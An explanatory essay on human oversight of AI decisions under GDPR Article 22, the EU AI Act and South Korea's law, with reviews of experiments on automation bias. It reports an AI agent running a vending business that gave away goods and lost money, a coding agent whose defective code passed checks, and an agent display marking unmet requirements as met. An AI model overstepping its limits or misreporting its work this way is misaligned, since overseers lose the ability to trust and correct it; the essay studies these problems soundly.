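### The EU's proposed changes

The EU has also considered loosening its rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It would have reworded Article 22 as a list of cases where solely automated decisions are allowed. The three grounds would have stayed, but a company could have called automation necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

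EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposed rewording moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, made the same complaint. The proposal was milder than the British reform, which dropped the list of grounds for most data. Still, the rewording might have cast doubt on the SCHUFA ruling that companies must comply even if no one invokes the right.

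EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states then dropped the change to Article 22. The EU had not adopted the change by late May 2026, when the member states' governments were still discussing a revised text of the data protection amendments in the Council of the EU (2026). The Commission's AI Act amendments are a separate proposal and moved faster.

### Does the rule reward a token human?

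Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A bank in the EU that lets software refuse loans therefore needs an exception, must explain the logic and must offer a review. If it adds a clerk to the process, it may not have to do any of this. Cloisters, a barristers' chambers, notes in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* that critics have long worried about the word "solely" for this reason. The cheapest way to satisfy the rule would be to hire someone to approve the software's decisions without reviewing them. Baum and Laux observe that people widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop, and hiring such a person would meet that requirement.

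Courts have mostly refused to let companies avoid the rules through token human involvement. Uber lost its case even though two people were involved in its decisions. In SCHUFA, the credit score would still count as the decision if clerks at the firm's clients nearly always followed it, however many clerks were employed. The CJEU had reasoned similarly in its 2022 ruling on airline passenger data, which required staff to review automated matches individually. Under these rulings, a token human gives a company no real protection. Adding one may be worse than openly automating, because the company will have ignored duties that it owed all along.

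That reply is convincing about what the law requires, but less so about what companies will do, since they can get away with token human review if nobody checks. The drivers in Amsterdam had the support of a union and a data rights organisation. Most people who are refused a loan have neither, and may never learn that a score was involved. Regulators can investigate without waiting for a complaint, and the EU's data protection authorities have chosen automated decisions in recruitment for their joint enforcement action in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

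British law has also weakened lenders' incentive to pretend that a clerk decides. A British lender that can automate lawfully would save only the cost of the safeguards by pretending, whereas an EU lender that doesn't qualify for an exception would avoid a ban.

Neither version deals well with a clerk whose review is more than a token but only a weak check. Suppose she spends five minutes on each file, understands the score and occasionally changes the outcome. Her involvement is probably meaningful, so the applicant loses the right to a second human review under Article 22, and the bank no longer has to explain the score's logic under the rule in Dun & Bradstreet. Yet the score may still have decided most of the cases. The EU AI Act partly addresses this problem, because Article 14 requires effective oversight of high-risk systems even when a person makes the final decision.

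## The EU AI Act's duty of effective oversight

The EU AI Act works much like the EU's safety rules for products such as lifts and medical devices. The duty of effective oversight in Article 14 therefore falls first on the company that designed the software, and it applies whether or not a clerk makes the final decision.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days before that date postponed it to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

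### Which systems count as high-risk

Article 14 covers only *high-risk* systems, which face stricter duties under the Act because of where organisations use them. Annex III lists eight areas, including recruitment, education, policing, border control, justice and essential services such as credit and public benefits. AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The Act doesn't cover military systems.

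A system in one of the eight areas is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The provider (the company that develops the system or puts it on the market) makes this judgment itself, but it must document its reasons and register the system. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so software that ranks job applicants on their CVs is high-risk even if a recruiter reads every CV.

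*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the product group. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component. The Act also no longer applies directly to industrial machinery, as was already the case for cars and aircraft, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

### A duty to make oversight possible

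The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the official text as amended in July 2026. The article's first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, but the Act doesn't define "effectively".

Under the second paragraph, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The overseer is therefore supposed to catch what the engineers missed, which is difficult because the overseer usually knows less about the system than they do. Providers must also plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter using a tool meant for ranking applicants to reject people without reading their applications.

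Under the third paragraph, oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the *deployer* (the organisation that uses the system in its work) to carry out, or do both. A provider could therefore sell a tool with few built-in controls and instruct its customers to check the results by hand, if that is enough for the risk.

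The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

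None of this requires a human in the loop, and a human on the loop can be enough. The item on automation bias is weaker than it first appears because it concerns only awareness, and a person can be aware of a bias and still have it.

### Two people for a face match

The fifth paragraph of Article 14 is much stricter, but applies only to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

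Suppose a football stadium lawfully uses such a system to spot banned fans, and it produces 20 false matches per game. If one guard checks each match and wrongly confirms one in ten, the stadium turns away two innocent people per game. If a second guard must also confirm each match, and errs at the same rate but independently, the stadium turns away one innocent person every five games. Most of that benefit disappears if the second guard sees the first guard's answer, or if the same blurred photograph misleads both. The word "separately" addresses the first problem but not the second. Separate verification also requires more than the two unexplained signatures in the Uber case.

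The requirement for two checks doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match can do more harm in these areas than at a stadium gate, since it may lead to an arrest or a refused entry. When police search recorded footage for a suspect, Article 26 still generally requires them to get authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, from a judge or another authority whose decisions are binding. It also bars them from relying solely on the match for a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone.

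### What the deployer owes

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' general duties, which include assigning oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is close to the definition of meaningful human involvement, except that it doesn't mention time. An inspector could argue that "support" includes enough time to do the job, but the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

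Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor the system on that basis. If the instructions tell an employer to review a sample of rejected applicants every week, the employer has a legal duty to do so. Vague instructions leave the employer with a vague duty. Providers therefore write a good part of their customers' legal obligations, and they have a commercial reason to ask for little, because customers buy this software to save labour.

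If a deployer has reason to think using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers of Annex III systems must tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

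The 2026 amendment softened a related duty on general staff training. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support their staff's learning. The stricter training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

### A recruitment tool and its inspector

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 1,200 applications for 15 trainee manager posts. It uses a vendor's software to rank them, and the software marks 1,000 as "not recommended". The vendor is the provider and the supermarket is the deployer. The Act doesn't prescribe particular features, but the two companies could meet Article 14's list roughly like this:

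| The overseer must be able to | The vendor could supply | An inspector could ask to see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understand limits and monitor | Error rates for different groups of applicants, and running totals of who gets rejected | Test results, and the recruiter's notes on anything odd |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A setting that hides the score until the recruiter has formed a first view | Training records, and how often the recruiter disagreed |
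| Interpret the output | Reasons for each ranking that a recruiter can check against the CV | The recruiter explaining a few rankings that the inspector picks |
| Disregard or override | A button that returns an applicant to the pool | Logs of overrides, and what happened to those applicants |
| Stop the system | A halt that keeps every application and sends no rejections | A demonstration, and the manual procedure that takes over |

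The supermarket should appoint someone who knows what the job involves and can return an applicant to the pool without asking the hiring manager. A junior assistant who has completed an online course would lack that authority, and the store director, who has it, might not know how the ranking works.

Time is the harder problem, because reading all 1,000 rejected applications at three minutes each would take 50 hours and lose much of the time the software saved. Reading a random 100 would take five hours. If the software had wrongly rejected 40 good applicants, that sample would contain about four of them. Returning those four to the pool would satisfy the item on overriding but leave 36 people wrongly rejected. It would be more useful to look for what the four have in common and, if the software is at fault, reopen the other 900 files.

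Some faults are visible only across many cases. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recalls that Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool after finding that it marked down CVs that mentioned women's activities. A recruiter reading one such CV would have seen a middling score and no obvious mistake. The ability to override single results therefore depends on monitoring, which is the first item on the list and the easiest for a busy recruiter to neglect.

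The inspector would start with the provider's documentation, to which authorities can require full access, as the law firm Steptoe notes. An article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warned deployers that they would need evidence of how they use, monitor, log and escalate each system, and that many wrongly regard this as the vendor's job. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a Commission forum, suggests a good test, which is whether the organisation could show, six months later, what the reviewer saw, which version of the model was running and what confidence score it displayed. At the supermarket, a log entry that reads "reviewed by recruiter, 14:02" would fail because it records none of these details.

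The minimum period for keeping logs is also six months. If an applicant rejected in January complains in September, the supermarket may have lawfully deleted the logs, unless another law required it to keep them longer.

### Checklists and tests of overseers

Nobody outside the vendor has to check the recruitment tool before it is sold. Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance, and only biometric systems in that group may need an outside assessor. The effect of the oversight duty therefore depends heavily on what counts as evidence that oversight works.

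*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches. In one, an auditor uses a checklist with items such as whether the overseer has received adequate training, whether they have been told about over-trusting AI, and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap and familiar, but the supermarket could pass by showing its recruiter one slide on automation bias, because the checklist covers what the company supplied rather than whether the recruiter can catch a bad ranking.

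The alternative is to test the overseers themselves. Researchers would have them supervise the system for a set period and measure whether they noticed faulty outputs, stepped in when necessary and overrode the right results. Researchers could also compare designs, such as two ways of explaining a ranking, and keep the one that helps people catch more errors.

Such tests need to be fairly large. Suppose the supermarket plants 20 wrong rankings among real ones and its recruiter catches 16, or 80%. The recruiter's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. If the supermarket planted 200 errors and the recruiter caught 160, the range would narrow to about 74% to 85%. But if one file in ten contained a planted error, the recruiter would have to read 2,000 files, which would take 100 hours at three minutes each. The test must also count good rankings that the recruiter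 wrongly overturns, since someone who overrides everything would catch every error.

Langer and colleagues add that results from one workplace may not transfer to another, and that it is unclear whether to repeat a test after each software update or change of staff. Some errors also have no agreed answer to test against. No ranking can satisfy all the definitions of fairness at once, so researchers can't always say which rankings the recruiter should have overturned. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using a test where the checklist gives no clear result. That seems right for a small employer. A vendor with hundreds of customers could reasonably do more, because it can spread the cost of a good experiment across them. Existing experiments on overseers give good reason not to assume that they perform well.

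Technical standards are supposed to settle much of this. Authorities presume that a provider that follows a *harmonised standard* meets the matching legal requirement, so in practice the standard would largely decide what "effectively" means. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then publishes them. In April 2025 the European bodies CEN and CENELEC were still developing a trustworthiness framework, and a separate international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, was at the committee draft stage. The late arrival of standards was a main reason given in the July 2026 amending regulation for postponing the high-risk rules.

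Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has produced a guideline on Article 14, but national guidance doesn't carry the same presumption of compliance. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying both Article 14 and Article 26. Langer and colleagues warn that until there are concrete criteria, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best oversight available.

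### Fines and who imposes them

Providers can be fined for breaching Article 14 through Article 16, which requires them to make their systems meet all the high-risk requirements. The Act's list of fines names Article 16 but not Article 14. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that follows the Act, providers that breach Article 16 and deployers that breach their Article 26 duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is somewhat less than the GDPR's maximum.

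For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. The 2026 amendment extended this rule to slightly larger firms, called small mid-caps. A vendor with 500 employees and a turnover of €100 million now faces a maximum fine of €3 million for selling a tool that nobody can properly oversee, down from €15 million before the amendment.

National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police product safety, will enforce the duty in most cases. The Commission's AI Office alone will supervise systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. It also has sole charge of systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and the courts. If an AI developer sold a supermarket a recruitment tool based on its own language model, the AI Office would supervise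 the developer and a national authority would supervise the supermarket. An inspector looking into whether an applicant was wrongly rejected might then need evidence that another authority holds.

The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records and ask staff for explanations. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company cooperates. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the Office must say within four months whether it will.

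A rejected applicant can complain to the authority, and in many cases can ask the employer to explain the role the system played. The Act doesn't provide compensation, so an applicant who wants it has to rely on data protection, discrimination or national liability law.

### New dates, and systems already on sale

The European Parliament adopted its position on the amending regulation on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The member states approved it on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates:

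| Systems | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

These dates apply to both Article 14 and Article 26. The legislators argued that applying the rules before standards and national authorities were ready would have raised costs unnecessarily. The argument has some merit, since a vendor can't easily design for a requirement that nobody has specified. But people whose applications these systems rank will have to rely on older laws for 16 more months.

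Under Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble to the amending regulation, a system counts as on the market once the provider has lawfully put the first unit of that type and model on the market. If a vendor releases a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can go on selling the same version in 2031, and neither the vendor nor a supermarket that buys it then will have to meet Article 14 or 26.

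Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems have not changed. A city council would have to appoint a competent overseer for an old, unchanged recruitment tool, while a private company such as a supermarket would not. Certain large EU databases have until the end of 2030.

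The importance of this exemption depends on what counts as a significant change. The Act's original preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, equates it with a "substantial modification", the Act's term for changes that require a new assessment. Correcting a spelling mistake in the interface surely doesn't qualify, and replacing the underlying model probably does. Retraining the same model on newer applications is harder to classify. The Act doesn't treat changes that the provider planned in its first assessment as substantial, which matters for systems that keep learning, but an old system never had such an assessment.

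Most vendors update their software often, so many old systems will probably lose the exemption within a few years. But the exemption also gives vendors a perverse incentive to keep an old model unchanged even when a better one exists.

### Whether anyone can oversee an agent

When drafting the Act, EU legislators mostly had in mind software that produces a score or recommendation for someone to consider. An AI agent, however, might advertise a job, search for candidates, test them and arrange interviews without waiting for anyone. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 suits such systems badly. In their view, the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each human actor has a distinct role. Agents make all three assumptions less reliable.

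Agents are hard to oversee partly because they can act faster than people can follow, start further agents and interact with other companies' agents. Even experts have a limited understanding of how agents reach decisions. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt the value of kill switches that shut a system down after a specified event, because somebody has to foresee the event and describe it.

In one experiment, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked popular drinks, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A human supervisor would presumably have stopped the fish order. The discounts would have been harder to catch, because each one might have looked like reasonable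 customer service and only the total showed that the business was failing.

Many agents also fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. An office assistant that answers email usually isn't. But if the supermarket told that assistant to rank job applicants, the supermarket could count as the provider of a high-risk system because it had changed the system's purpose. It would then have to meet Article 14's design requirements for software it didn't design.

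Baum, Kiener and colleagues accept much of this diagnosis in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). They argue that approving every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing patterns afterwards may come too late. In their example, a professor's agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Each time it declines a meeting, the decision is defensible, but together the refusals cut a student off from supervision.

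Baum and colleagues conclude that people should exercise much of their oversight before the agent acts. The person in charge sets the rules, values and limits within which the agent works, and the conditions under which it must stop and hand over to a person. Afterwards, the person in charge reads the records, compares what happened with what they intended, and revises the limits for the next round. People still intervene during the work, but mostly when one of those conditions is met. Baum and colleagues borrow this approach from older research on automated machinery, in which a supervisor's job shifts from watching the machine to planning its work and learning from the results.

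A recruitment agent could work under limits like these:

- it may use only three approved testing tools and may not search applicants' social media;
- it hands over any application that mentions a disability;
- it pauses if its rejection rate for women rises well above the rate for men;
- it holds every rejection for 48 hours before sending it.

The last limit is probably the most important for Article 14, which requires that a person be able to override the output "in any particular situation". A recruiter can still cancel a rejection before it is sent. The employer has to wait two days, but the agent remains free to do everything else. Baum and colleagues argue that oversight in advance is compatible with Article 14. The text partly supports them, since it allows measures built in before sale and requires oversight suited to the system's autonomy. But limits alone would hardly be enough,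 because the article also requires that people be able to monitor the system and stop it while it runs.

The objection to kill switches applies to this approach too, because someone has to foresee a problem to write a condition for handing over. Permissions work better than prohibitions against unforeseen problems. An agent confined to three approved tools can't use a dubious personality test that nobody had heard of when the employer wrote the rules, whereas a list of banned tools would not have included it. But this works only if the software enforces the permission. A plain-language instruction is much weaker, because the agent may misread or ignore it.

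Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their method could turn into "oversight theatre", with well-kept documents that change nothing. They respond partly by assigning responsibility. In their view, whoever sets the limits must answer for harm within their role even if nobody could have foreseen it, though they may have a good excuse. If the agent breaks reasonable limits, the provider must also answer. They add that people shouldn't deploy a system they can't genuinely oversee. The Act arguably implies the same, since a provider may not sell a high-risk system that fails Article 14, but regulators have yet to apply that reasoning to an agent.

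### South Korea's lighter duty

South Korea already has a comparable duty in force. Its AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 34 requires businesses to provide for human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in listed areas such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending. Businesses must also provide for risk management, user protection, record-keeping and, where technically feasible, explanations of results.

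| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom it binds | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Businesses that develop high-impact AI or offer products and services that use it |
| What they must do | Enable five listed abilities and appoint competent overseers | Ensure human management and supervision |
| Who can enforce it | National authorities and the AI Office | The Ministry of Science and ICT |
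| What follows a breach | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | An order to correct or stop; up to 30 million won for ignoring it |
| When it applies | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Since January 2026, with fines suspended for at least a year |

Thirty million won is about US$20,000, and a company can be fined for lacking a human supervisor only if it first disobeys an order from the ministry. The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so businesses risk little more than official advice until at least January 2027. Even after that, the fine would hardly matter to a large company, but an order to stop a profitable service might.

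South Korea's Act may also leave out the organisation best placed to supervise the AI. It binds companies that develop AI or supply products and services based on it, while those that only use such products count as "users". A supermarket that bought a recruitment tool for its own hiring would probably be a user, so the oversight duty would fall on the vendor, which never meets the applicants.

When the Act took effect, the ministry indicated that very few systems in use would count as high-impact, chiefly because a person still made the final decision in most of them. Its main example of a system that could count was a fully driverless vehicle. On that approach, an employer's recruitment tool could stay outside the Act because a recruiter signs off on its rankings, and the supervision duty would not apply even if the recruiter never read them.

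## Experiments on how well people oversee AI

Rules on human oversight depend on people's ability to notice and correct an AI system's mistakes. Psychologists were testing this ability in flight crews in the 1990s, and researchers have since tested it in recruiters, doctors and programmers. In most of these experiments, people missed many of the errors, and in some they also rejected good advice.

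### A review of 41 oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep discretion over decisions, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

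Green argues that human oversight policies rely on people to check an algorithm's output case by case, which people do badly. Green concludes that the policies make faulty tools look acceptable without making them safer, and shift blame from those who chose the tool to those who operate it.

The first step of Green's argument is hard to dispute. The developer of COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of rearrest, acknowledged that the tool makes mistakes and told staff to override it where appropriate. But Green is discussing only human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, so the argument doesn't cover an engineer who monitors error rates across thousands of cases or a director who can switch the system off.

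Green supports the second step with field evidence as well as experiments. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often departed from risk scores, but typically to detain people whom the tool had recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust it more when it was wrong.

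Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were one exception, overriding many of their screening tool's errors. It is also debatable whether a judge who detains someone against a tool's advice has made a mistake, since the judge may have weighed something the score leaves out. That possibility is a much weaker excuse for the racial disparity.

Green's main example for the third step is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green convincingly objects that a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and one that does needs a better safeguard than the judge's discretion. The third step is harder to test as a general claim about policy, because nobody knows how many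 agencies would have given up their tools if they hadn't been able to promise a human check.

### Blaming the nearest human

When an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, even if that person had little control over what went wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the person who takes the blame can protect the manufacturer and the managers in a similar way.

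Green, who cites Elish's 2019 work, describes a case in Detroit where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" work rather than facial recognition, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and commanding officer faced discipline.

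The detective could have investigated properly and didn't, so some of the blame was fair. But the detective hadn't chosen the system. An oversight clause can make this kind of outcome more likely if it names an overseer but lets others decide the tool and the workload.

### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled more than a hundred experiments on people working with AI. According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. They did worse in decision tasks but better in tasks that involved creating something. Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better than the people, but when it wasn't, the combination did better than either alone.

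This comparison is demanding because a doctor with AI can outperform a doctor without it and still count as a loss if the AI alone would have done better. But it is the relevant comparison for anyone who wants to add a human check to a system that already works well. Newer experiments look more closely at what people do when the AI is biased or wrong.

One of the largest experiments comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or played a game that tested whether they repaid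 money. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen had done.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those who received advice which kind of AI they had, and warned the generic AI group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

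The warning did not change how closely people followed the advice. Professionals who decided alone had favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into a preference for men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove bias based on nationality.

But the professionals gave the AI's advice little weight. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals' decisions still passed on the discrimination, even though they were too sceptical to benefit from the accuracy. Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions only automation bias, so training based on its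 wording could miss algorithm aversion.

In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment was a short online task with payments of about €4 to €6, so a recruiter who meets the applicants and is held responsible for a bad hire might behave differently.

### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

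*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received sound recommendations, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

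Reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9% and those with faulty advice 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. These averages include three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the whole gap came from the other three, faulty advice lowered scores on those by roughly 23 points before adjustment. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

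Because no group worked without AI, the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, and the trial can't show whether the misled doctors would have done better alone.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

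AI advice can still improve results overall even when people miss some of its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each and left GPT-4's own mistakes in its advice. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI.

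Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help doctors spot errors, but their figures support this only weakly. Radiologists who saw the explanation followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw the answer with little or no explanation. The explained answers were also right slightly more often (80% against 75%). Radiologists did worst with a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, which resembles normal medical practice, following a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases.

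*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors in real clinics who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't, and found no detectable difference that would suggest copying from the chatbot. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison didn't test whether the doctors would catch the chatbot's mistakes.

### Checking an agent's finished work

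Someone who supervises an AI agent usually has to judge finished work rather than a single recommendation. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew basic Python to complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

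Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so another set of defects could have given a very different average. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

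In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the required check, so laziness doesn't explain the failures. The extra work was often too general to help, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 tasks participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they failed to recognise what it meant. In 34 of 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at four or five out of five, so an employer learns little from asking overseers whether they checked properly.

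Professionals use similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. Tests of that kind missed the defects in the Python experiment.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display to help people oversee an agent that browses the web. It listed the requirements of the task and the assumptions the agent had made, with links to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology firm each judged eight of the agent's answers, four with the ordinary log and four with the new display. Half the answers were wrong.

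The new display cut the average time people took to identify a wrong answer from 271 to 230 seconds. Accuracy hardly changed, with 35 of 48 judgments correct on the old display and 37 on the new one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 on the old one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the new display's green check marks contributed to this higher confidence, because a mark could appear beside a requirement that the agent had classed as met even if it was not.

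### When review adds errors

Reviewers who correct some of an AI system's errors can still increase the total number of errors by overturning correct decisions, even if they rarely do so. Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 200 wrong. An official reviews every decision, catches 30% of the errors and wrongly overturns 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions. She fixes 60 errors, misses 140 and creates 98, so the total rises from 200 to 238.

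Other rates give different totals:

| Share of errors caught | Share of correct decisions wrongly overturned | Errors after review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1% | 238 |
| 49% | 1% | 200 |
| 60% | 1% | 178 |
| 30% | 0.6% | 199 |
| 30% | 0.2% | 160 |

There are 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, so the official reduces errors only if the share of wrong decisions she catches is more than 49 times the share of correct decisions she overturns. In general, review reduces errors when *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of cases the system gets wrong, *c* is the share of those errors the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of correct results the reviewer overturns.

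This condition is harder to meet when the system is more accurate. If the system got 1,000 claims wrong, the same official would reduce the errors to 790. If it got only 100 wrong, she would have to catch 99 of them to offset the 99 errors she introduced.

This also affects how to read the experiments, which usually contain far more errors than a good system would make at work. In the web agent study, participants with the ordinary log rejected two of the 24 correct answers. Because half the answers were wrong, their review would still have cut the errors from 24 to 13. If people who made mistakes at the same rates reviewed the 10,000 benefit claims, they would turn 200 errors into about 900. Two rejections are too few for a reliable estimate, but the example shows that a reviewer who reduces errors in an experiment can increase them at work, where the system makes fewer.

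The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. The official in the first example would still do more good than harm if each error she fixed was more than about 1.6 times as harmful as each one she created. That might well be true if she reviewed only refusals, because her corrections would restore money to people entitled to it, while her mistakes would pay some people who weren't. Canada's immigration department similarly allows only officers to refuse applications.

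### What improves oversight

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a remedy. In this second trial, 72 doctors who had training in AI assessed six cases, again with errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic-light rating and a score for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

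The ratings came from three other language models, so much of the improvement may be due to those models detecting the first model's errors and showing the doctor where to look. That is a good result for patients, but if all the models make the same mistake, the doctor will see a favorable rating beside a wrong diagnosis.

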